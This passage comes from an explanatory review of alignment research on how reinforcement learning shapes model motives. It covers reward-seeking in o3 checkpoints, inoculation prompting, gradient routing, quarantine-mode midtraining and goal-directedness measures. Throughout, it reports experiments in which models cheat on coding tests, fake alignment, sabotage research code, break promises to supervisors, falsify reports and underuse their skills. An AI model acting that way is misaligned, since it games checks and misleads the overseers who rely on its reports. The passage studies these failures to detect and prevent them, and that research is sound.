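Another version used the years 2024 to 2027 as labels. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model on that year but not on 2026 or 2027, and after further training on 2026 the model still did worse on 2027. This could be a problem for a developer who plans to fix bad behaviour by training on new tasks as they come in, since each round might fix the behaviour only on the tasks it includes.

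Barzdukas and colleagues planted all these dispositions themselves and made the labels deliberately obvious. Their experiments show that RL can select a whole pattern of behaviour by rewarding one part of it. They don't measure how often ordinary pretraining produces such neatly bundled behaviours, and an ordinary model may well have a helpful habit that covers both labels.

### Broad misbehaviour after learning to cheat

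In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to an ordinary training run. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on coding environments Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims, and trying to sabotage research code.

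The reward had covered only the programming tasks, so learning to cheat had changed what the model was inclined to do in situations outside its training. But the model had extra information that helped it discover the hacks, so the experiment does not show how often RL would lead to this change without that information.

Such broad effects may arise because a model that learns to cheat comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal in its own right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention this explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and add that inoculation prompting, a change to the instructions during training, can partly prevent these effects.

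### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

A reward-seeking model chooses actions based on what it believes its grader will reward. A model can earn a high reward without reward-seeking, or even without knowing that a grader exists. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A coding model might hack its reward by habitually skipping hard tests, without ever considering who checks them, while a reward-seeker might behave impeccably because it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

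The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, give an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Reading such reasoning is an unreliable way to measure the tendency, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Describing a grader in the prompt can also fail, because a capable model may disbelieve the description, or recognise it as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks that treated an invented fact as true.

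Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it might be trying to please the grader. But it might also have inferred that users like them, or the documents might just have brought them to mind. To rule this out, the researchers made two copies of the model. In one, the documents imply that the grader prefers feature *f* and some other authority prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

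$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{other authority prefers } f)$$

Both copies' training text mentions list comprehensions equally often, so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

They applied this to several checkpoints of an o3 run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

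The researchers then tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents implied either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
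|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had read any documents. It kept the promise mainly when it believed honesty would score well. A second evaluation, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that a similar model based on Kimi K2.5 moved far less, which matched Redwood's judgement that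 it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

A growing gap could reflect skill rather than motivation, because a late checkpoint may be better at inferring what the documents imply for a new task. But that skill should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and the EU law, and those stayed fairly flat. A narrower skill, such as recognising tasks that resemble those graders scored in training, could still contribute. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its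 own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified.

### A failed replication on Olmo 3

All these checkpoints came from one training run at one company. Outsiders can repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji (2026) did so as part of a course, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not replicate the effect.

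Several differences between the two models could account for this:

- Olmo 3 may have had too little RL. Even in o3, the gap on the promise evaluation was small at the early checkpoint, and a shorter run might never get beyond that stage.
- Olmo 3 imitated good answers and learned from comparisons between better and worse ones before RLVR began. Its habits may have been more settled by then than those of a model in a run aimed only at capabilities.
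- Tasks in which a model works with files and tools offer more signs of a grader than a mathematics problem does. Training with fewer such tasks would give a model less occasion to think about graders.
- A weaker model may absorb the invented beliefs without connecting them to its own situation, in which case the method would miss reward-seeking that exists.

RLVR did change another untargeted trait in the same family of models. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions with 32 billion weights that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The later version mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to suit the tester. But a model has to recognise that it is being graded before it can aim at the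 grade, and on this evidence longer training may make this more common.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking starts out rare, the policy gradient should be slow to strengthen it, just as it was slow to strengthen a rarely used method in the practice example. *Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a mathematical model to explore how it could win anyway. The model divides attempts in each training environment into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Average reward is then

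$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, *a* is their average reward and *b* is the average reward of the rest. The post calls *b* the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another. Both *a* and *b* improve with practice and can eventually reach the same maximum.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in two ways. It may work better from the start, so that training reinforces it before the local skill catches up, or it may start out no better but improve fast enough with practice to overtake the local skill. Otherwise, the model learns the local habits and reward-seeking stays rare.

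Adding environments shifts practice toward reward-seeking if thinking about the grader is useful in all of them. As a rough calculation, suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, practice at reward-seeking in one environment helps equally in every other, and local skills don't transfer. For every 100 attempts in each of *N* environments, the model gets 99 attempts' worth of practice at each local skill and *N* at reward-seeking. With one environment, it gets 99 times as much practice at the local skill, but with 99 environments the amounts are equal. If only 0.1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the amounts are equal at 999 environments.

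The post finds a similar relationship in its own equations, which also let the inclination to seek reward spread between environments. It defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. It also held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skill and in how similar they were to one another.

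Even when rare, reward-seeking can overcome the advantage of more common dispositions because it improves with practice across all tasks, while each competing disposition improves only with its own practice. This result assumes that reward-seeking brings some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post describes other simplifications as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve attempts in which the model does think about reward.

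Readers of *Physics of RL* objected to the two main assumptions. One said that drives specific to a context might make the best strategies more obvious and easier to learn than a general interest in reward does. Another argued that if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in each environment, a model gains little from learning both. A coding model that tries to work out what the tests check still needs the skill to write the program. The same reader noted that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful in many environments, so varied training might favour general reasoning skills at least as much as an interest in the grader.

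The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because nobody varied the number of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes testing it directly by training a language model to reason about reward in a known share of its attempts, then running RL on copies of that model with different numbers of environments. If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a smaller starting share in copies that train on more environments.

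## Whether a skill can be learned without the motive that came with it

If a coding model has learned to fix bugs and also to cheat on tests, its developer will want to keep the skill and remove the rest. Whether this is possible depends on how closely the skill and the motive are entangled. Entanglement can have three strengths:

- Coincidence: the model learned the skill and the motive in the same attempts, but nothing else connects them.
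- Shared machinery: some of the same weights or internal features produce both.
- Necessity: no model could have the skill without the motive.

A model might learn a skill and a motive together by coincidence, because the two share machinery inside the network, or because the skill requires the motive. Each explanation needs different evidence. If the connection is a coincidence, changing the prompts or examples should let the model learn the skill alone under the same reward. To show shared machinery, a researcher has to intervene inside the network, for example by switching off a feature, and find that the skill and the motive weaken together. A single model that has the skill without the motive is enough to show that the skill doesn't require it. Showing that the skill does require the motive is much harder, because repeated failures to separate the two might only mean that the methods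 were poor.

OpenAI found that training GPT-4o to give incorrect answers in a narrow domain made it broadly unethical, and that a set of internal "misaligned persona" features that mediate this behaviour became more active. These features link one kind of misbehaviour to another. To establish that a skill also depends on them, researchers would have to show that suppressing them makes the model worse at something useful.

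The view that the motive is necessary also conflicts with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of ability. Predicting what an action will lead to is, on this account, separate from choosing what to aim for. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will use the same search to look for ways to lose. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose main goal is to stay ignorant.

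The thesis is about which minds are possible, but training may produce only some of them. For example, every model that learns to code under a certain reward might also learn to cheat, even if an honest coder is possible in principle. So developers need to know whether any practical training method produces the skill without the motive.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting changes only the instructions to test whether a model can learn a skill without the motive that came with it. The developer uses a prompt to request or permit the unwanted behaviour during training, and removes the prompt afterwards.

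If permission already makes the model likely to cheat, training has less left to change. Suppose the coding model cheats in 5% of attempts, cheating earns more reward than honest work, and training continues until the model cheats 99% of the time. The odds of cheating, meaning the share of cheating attempts divided by the share of honest ones, rise from 1/19 to 99. If a prompt raises the starting share to 90%, the odds only have to rise from 9 to 99. In the simplest case, training multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the prompt is present. Removing the prompt then leaves odds of

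$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{99}{9}=\frac{11}{19}$$

which means the model cheats in about 37% of attempts.

| Cheating during training, with the prompt | Cheating afterwards, without the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% → 99% (the prompt has no effect) | 99% |
| 90% → 99% | 37% |
| 98% → 99% | 10% |
| 90% → 99.9% | 85% |

If this account is right, a prompt that elicits more cheating should inoculate better. Anthropic researchers found such a correlation, but it was noisy, so choosing a good prompt in advance may be difficult. The last row shows how longer training could undo the benefit, because each further rise in the odds carries over to ordinary prompts. The researchers also found that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the effect.

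Permission also changes which motives lead to cheating. A model that cheats against instructions may not care what its developer wants, while a model with permission can cheat out of obedience. If both motives earn the same reward, training should favour the one that starts out more common, as in Geodesic's model of tied motives. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that the inoculation prompt evokes associations the model already has, which explain away the bad behaviour. An irrelevant prompt evokes no such associations and does not inoculate.

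In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. With inoculation prompts, the model still cheated during training, but it then showed less of the broader misbehaviour. A model can therefore learn to cheat without acquiring all the other motives that came with cheating in the original experiment.

Other results are less encouraging. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied reward hacking outside a company's production training and found that a prompt asking the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misalignment. The rates were mostly low and the error bars fairly wide, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* mentions another study in which the model still hacked after training despite inoculation.

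A prompt may also need to be very specific. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that, for complex traits, the only successful prompt was based heavily on the prompt that had generated the training data. A developer with only a general idea of what might go wrong could not write such a prompt.

### Storing the cheating in removable neurons

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, control which weights learn from which attempts. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original network and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

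1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on.
2. A monitor flags the attempts in which it detects cheating, but does not change their reward.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other attempts update both adapters.
4. The model also practises on separate "anchor" problems that offer no way to cheat, with only the retain adapter switched on.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

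They applied this to the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a coding version of Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. The model had to return both a solution and the program that tests it. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

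When Ward and colleagues penalised detected cheating, the model stopped substituting tests and deleted the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. Under GRAFT, the model substituted the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. Once they deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before RL, and solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2%. (Elsewhere they describe the gain as roughly 16 points.)

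Most of this improvement must have come from practicing Countdown, because training on the anchor problems alone raised the score only slightly. Separating the updates also mattered, because when both adapters learned from every attempt, the model became just as good at the game but still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one adapter was removed.

GRAFT may have worked here partly because it left one way of cheating available. The model already earned full reward by substituting the test, so the undetectable methods had little advantage and never became common. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. They suggest two other mechanisms because undetected cheating remained common in some of their experiments. The forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, so that such cheating causes smaller updates, as in inoculation. Or the adapter may contain features useful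 for cheating and therefore absorb most of each update. Their evidence for this last mechanism is weak.

They also tested the Countdown model on two other sets of coding problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, modified so that it could cheat.

| Model | HumanEval: cheated | HumanEval: solved | LeetCode: cheated | LeetCode: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
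| After RL, both adapters | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| After RL, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters cheated mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which it could not have done in Countdown. The forget adapter had therefore acquired something more general than a single trick. It helped cause cheating in a new situation, so it is close to a motivation in the sense of an internal feature that carries over. But in four of five further prompt variants, the adapter hardly affected the rate of cheating.

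The effect on the intended skill also varied. Deleting the adapter did not lower performance on the two tests in the table, but it lowered it by 3 to 7 points in those four variants. The anchor problems came from LeetCode, and training on them alone gave better results on both tests (75.1% on HumanEval and 46.4% on LeetCode). Countdown is therefore the better evidence that a model can keep a skill it learned alongside cheating.

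Ward and colleagues found larger losses in performance with a 135-million-weight model on six simple tasks. In one task, "A banana is indeed yellow" received a slightly higher reward than "A banana is yellow", and the monitor could not detect "indeed". GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method, but often left the model worse at the intended task than a penalty did. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six tasks and below its starting level in another.

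One possible reason is that honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting one can remove part of the skill. The model may also cheat on every attempt and never practise the intended skill. In one version of a number-sorting task, the model copied out the unsorted list whether or not this earned a reward, so GRAFT had almost no honest attempts to learn from. This follows from premise 1, because no choice of weights can preserve a skill the model never practised.

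GRAFT also needs some labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that uses the model's internal activity instead of labelled examples. That version suppressed about 63% of hacking, whereas earlier methods that used labels suppressed nearly all of it.

### A special mode for misbehaviour

O'Brien, Young and their colleagues at Geodesic and elsewhere tried to teach a model in advance that bad behaviour belongs to a particular context. They added a new token to the vocabulary to mark a "quarantine" mode. A new token has no earlier meaning to interfere with this training, and developers can stop the model from producing it afterwards.

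Researchers trained a pretrained 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Training at this stage, between pretraining and post-training, is called midtraining. The documents described AI systems that deceived people, gave dangerous advice or helped malicious users when in quarantine mode, but behaved well otherwise. The researchers then trained the model to hold ordinary conversations, and finally to imitate harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the quarantine token in its prompt. Some versions of the advice also had a harmless trait, such as being written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse.

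Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that saw the same prompts but had not read the documents. On six other tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%. The writing styles still carried over to ordinary prompts, so the model had not ignored everything it learned in quarantine mode. Standard inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better and did about as well on the other tests.

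In a later experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used GRPO to reward dangerous advice. The model that had read about all three kinds of misbehaviour showed almost no misalignment outside the marked mode in any run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. They then based half the reward on following formatting instructions, such as ending every sentence with the word "conference". The model got steadily better at following these instructions, with or without the token.

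The model with the marked mode could use the useful formatting skill outside that mode, but doing so made misbehaviour more likely. When O'Brien and colleagues added formatting instructions to their test questions, misalignment rose appreciably in this model but hardly at all in the one trained with inoculation prompts.

### How a marked mode can leak

Ordinary words could also trigger the misbehaviour without the special token. O'Brien and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was in one of several modes.

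| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine, as an ordinary word | 51% | 37% |

Before the model learned to give risky advice, all four prompts led to almost no misbehaviour, so the words gained their effect during that training. With the word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as the model that had not read the documents.

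Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found similar leaks after inoculation prompting. A model could appear safe on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. Leaks were less common when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, but neither eliminated them. These results may overstate the problem in RL, which normally has both features.

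Mixing bad examples with good ones can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest showed helpful behaviour. Under standard conditions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. When prompted to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training had narrowed the situations in which the motive appeared but had not removed it, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions might wrongly conclude that it was gone.

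The quarantine method was also sensitive to its settings. It did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Expanding the document set from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the method less effective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the descriptions of misbehaviour better than the condition attached to them.

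### The case for shaping motives early

These methods are meant to contain a motive that training would otherwise spread. Riché and colleagues argue for influencing which motives a model explores in the first place. Reward determines a model's motives even less than its actions. A model negotiating a business deal, for example, might close it through real cooperation, flattery or subtle coercion, and earn the same reward in each case.

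They also argue that shaping motives creates less pressure to get around the developer's controls than blocking actions does. When a developer blocks a rewarding action, training tends to favour anything that evades the block, as happened when Ward and colleagues penalised only the cheating that their monitor could detect. A developer who encourages a cooperative motive does not have to block any rewarding action.

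Riché and colleagues expect companies to work out how to get models to explore different actions anyway, because this makes training more efficient. Companies have less incentive to control motives, since a good solution improves the product whatever the model's motive was. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has yet separated the effect of exploring different motives from the effect of exploring different actions.

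Geodesic Research applies this idea to the pre-RL checkpoint. Gandhi and colleagues had shown that a short period of imitation can give a model useful habits before RL, and Geodesic Research wants to do something similar for alignment. Its programme aims to produce checkpoints with four properties:

- They rarely try misaligned patterns of thought.
- They resist learning such patterns even when training reinforces them.
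- They do not carry unwanted patterns into new situations.
- They do not become broadly misaligned after learning one bad behaviour.

The group plans to compare several ways of preparing large open models before training them with RL on tasks with flawed rewards. It focuses on the period before RL because bad motives may be hard to remove once they form, and a more capable model might protect them.

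Geodesic Research also proposes a simple way to measure whether an early trait lasts. Researchers could train copies of a model to show, at different rates, a trait that has no effect on reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning. After RL, the researchers would check whether the initial differences between the copies had grown, shrunk or disappeared. This would test whether RL amplifies tied behaviours in language models as it does in bandit models.

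### Whether early shaping lasts

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems early in training reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased misalignment. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

The effects were less robust in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an experiment from March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then learned from worked examples and from RLVR on reasoning tasks, with no separate safety training.

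On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training.

This may not mean that RL removed the documents' effect, since the aligned copy's score on the multiple-choice questions stayed about constant or fell slightly during RL. The documents may have affected only situations like those they described, leaving little effect on the agent tests for RL to remove. A developer could repeat the documents during RL if the effect fades, but would need more varied documents if it never spreads to other situations.

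The content of the documents also mattered less than expected. On chat tests, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI usually scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make failures more salient and help the model learn good behaviour from RL. O'Brien and colleagues found, comparably, that documents describing a mode in which the AI turned every answer to baking also reduced misalignment, though generally less than documents about unsafe behaviour did.

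Even after successful shaping, enough training can still move a model towards a motive that gets more reward. Early shaping is therefore most promising when the developer can also prevent cheating from getting more reward than honest work.

### The strength of entanglement in these experiments

In the Countdown experiment, the model got better at the game while cheating less than before RL, which rules out a necessary link between that skill and cheating. Inoculation prompting and the quarantine experiments also separated useful or harmless traits from at least some of the misbehaviour that came with them. Much of the link in these cases looks coincidental, since changing the instructions or which weights were updated was enough to weaken it under the same reward.

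Coincidence alone does not explain everything, since GPT-4o's persona features and GRAFT's forget adapter both suggest shared mechanisms, mainly among different kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence that useful skills share mechanisms with bad motives is weaker. Deleting the forget adapter lowered performance in some tests, but honest attempts had also updated the adapter, which could explain the drop even if the skill has no deeper connection to cheating.

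The result may differ for skills that are harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their model probably knew German and the other writing styles already, so training only had to make it use them. They leave open whether their method would preserve a new skill. A stricter test would use software engineering tasks that reward cheating and that the model cannot yet do. Researchers would have to show that the model learned to do them honestly, and that its motives stayed the same under prompts resembling those from training.

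## Telling "will not" from "cannot"

Suppose a coding model fixes fewer bugs after its developer removes an unwanted motive. It may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but no longer use it. Researchers usually sort bad results into alignment failures, in which a model aims at something its developer didn't intend, and capability failures, in which it lacks the skill to do what it aims at. If dispositions affect which skills a model acquires, the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart.

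### Trying and succeeding

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment separates unwillingness from inability. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can but may still fail, or even misunderstand the request. An assistant who buys apples because they mistakenly believe the person wants them is still aligned.

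Goal misgeneralisation is the opposite combination, a working skill with the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in a platform game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark and colleagues recount. In new levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ran to the end without collecting it. In a capability failure, the agent would have headed for the coin but fallen into a pit.

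The reward in this game was correct, since it went only to agents that reached the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) stresses that a correct reward is not enough to produce the correct goal. The training levels never separated running right from seeking the coin, so both aims earned the same reward.

The coin agent is easy to classify because its jumping reveals its skill and its direction reveals its aim. The two copies of the coding model in the practice example are harder. One started out using a new method in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After 500 updates, their pass rates were 88% and 50%. Suppose the developer now tells the second copy to use the new method as often as the first copy does. It succeeds 55% of the time with that method and 50% with the old one, so its pass rate becomes

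$$0.96 \cdot 0.55 + 0.04 \cdot 0.50 \approx 0.55$$

The instruction closes about 5 points of the 38-point gap, and the rest comes from a lack of skill. The instructed copy is aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what the developer wants. But it lacks the skill only because it rarely tried the method during training.

### Three explanations for the same failure

A model's dispositions could explain a failure in three ways:

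- Unused skill: the model would succeed if it tried, but it doesn't try.
- Unpractised skill: the model tries and fails, because it seldom tried during training.
- Motive-bound skill: the model succeeds when it acts from one motive and fails when it acts from another, although it tries both times.

Barzdukas and colleagues' character Alice leaves skill unused by refusing questions the model could answer. But a model can also score low on a skill it has for reasons unrelated to its inclinations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% on a test of graduate-level science but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Anthropic's safeguards caused the drop.

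A motive-bound skill might arise if the coding model had only debugged carefully while thinking about what the hidden tests would check. Those thoughts could have become the cue for each later step. If a user asked for help with a program that had no tests, the model might sincerely try to help but debug less well than it would when thinking about tests, so its ability to debug would depend on why it was trying. This case is mostly hypothetical, since the experiments on separating skills from motives found few links that strong.

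A fourth explanation is ordinary inability, which involves no disposition. The network may be too small, or the developer may never have included the relevant tasks in training. Researchers should rule this out before attributing a lack of practice to the model's habits.

### Whether only the present matters

A model that didn't practise a skill during training may be unable to perform it now because of its past motivations, or at least its habits. A critic could object that this history adds nothing to a full description of the present model, since two networks with identical weights behave identically, whatever their histories.

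The critic is right about many decisions. A bank that wants to know whether the model can safely repair its date code today needs a measurement of the model's current skill, and so does someone who wants to know whether the model could carry out a dangerous task. Calling the failure misalignment would also be misleading, because that suggests the model is holding back an ability it doesn't have.

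But the cause of a failure matters to a developer planning another training run. In the practice example, the copy that tried the new method more often acquired the skill far sooner. A developer who mistook the other copy's failure for ordinary inability might pay for a larger network and give it the same habit of rarely trying the method. Later training can also hide the cause. If it made the second copy willing to use the new method, that copy would still be bad at it, and its choices would no longer show why.

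Even for the present model, a skill test doesn't measure how often the model chooses a method. Two models that both succeed 55% of the time with a method may choose it at different rates, and so improve at different speeds with more reinforcement learning. The critic can accept this, because the habit is part of the model's present state, but the model's history is still useful evidence of that habit. The objection therefore settles what to call the failure, but we still have to work out how to fix it.

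### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure unused skill directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

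where *R* is average performance: the model's own, that of random choices, and that of a model making full use of the same abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly in absolute terms.

In one task, a model had three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from that simpler task to simulate which tower the model would have built if it had measured as carefully as it did there.

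With five blocks, two chosen at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have a combined height of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's estimates in the simpler task are good enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but its actual towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 1.8/2.3, or about 0.78.

They tested eight models that were available in early 2025, all much weaker than current ones. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, though no block could be larger than that.

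In other tasks, the models had to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interfered. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect when told which tower to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable disposition.

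Everitt and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with the encouraging prompt, its towers fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

A low score is good evidence of unused skill, but there are other explanations. A model might measure well and plan well but lack the separate ability to keep track of both at once. Everitt and colleagues found that longer prompts did not explain the drop, and that the models' reasoning nearly always contained the right general plan. The model might also have a competing aim, such as keeping its answers short, which developers often train models to do. The skill would still be unused in that case, but because of the other aim and not simply because the model was making less effort.

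The measure compares the model with its own present abilities, so it cannot detect that a skill went unpractised. A model that never learned to average noisy readings would estimate heights badly in both tasks and could still score 1. The measure also overestimates goal-directedness if the model slacks on the simple task too. A motive-bound skill could look like either an unused skill or an inability, depending on whether the simple task evoked the right motive.

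*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that an agent may fail consistently because its ability is limited, rather than because it lacks the goal. It adds probes, which try to read goal-relevant information from a model's internal activity. If a probe can read the goal's location from an agent that fails to reach it, the agent is less likely to have failed because it lacked that information. But the information may not affect what the agent does.

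### Repeated errors and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model fails in the same way each time. They split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

They associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents. Suppose four models answer a question many times, and the right answer is A. The Brier score, one of the researchers' three error measures, adds up the squared differences between each answer and the correct one. It gives these results.

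| Answers over many attempts | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Always B | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 33% |
| All four equally often | 50% |
| A in 80% of attempts, B in 20% | 80% |

The last model's only mistake is B, yet most of its error counts as variance. For a model with only one kind of mistake, this version of error-incoherence equals one minus the error rate. A coding model that cheats the same way in 20% of its attempts would therefore look erratic, even if a stable motive caused every instance.

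Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. It was also higher in the longer half of a model's attempts at the same question, although the two halves were similarly accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

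They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance, as theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

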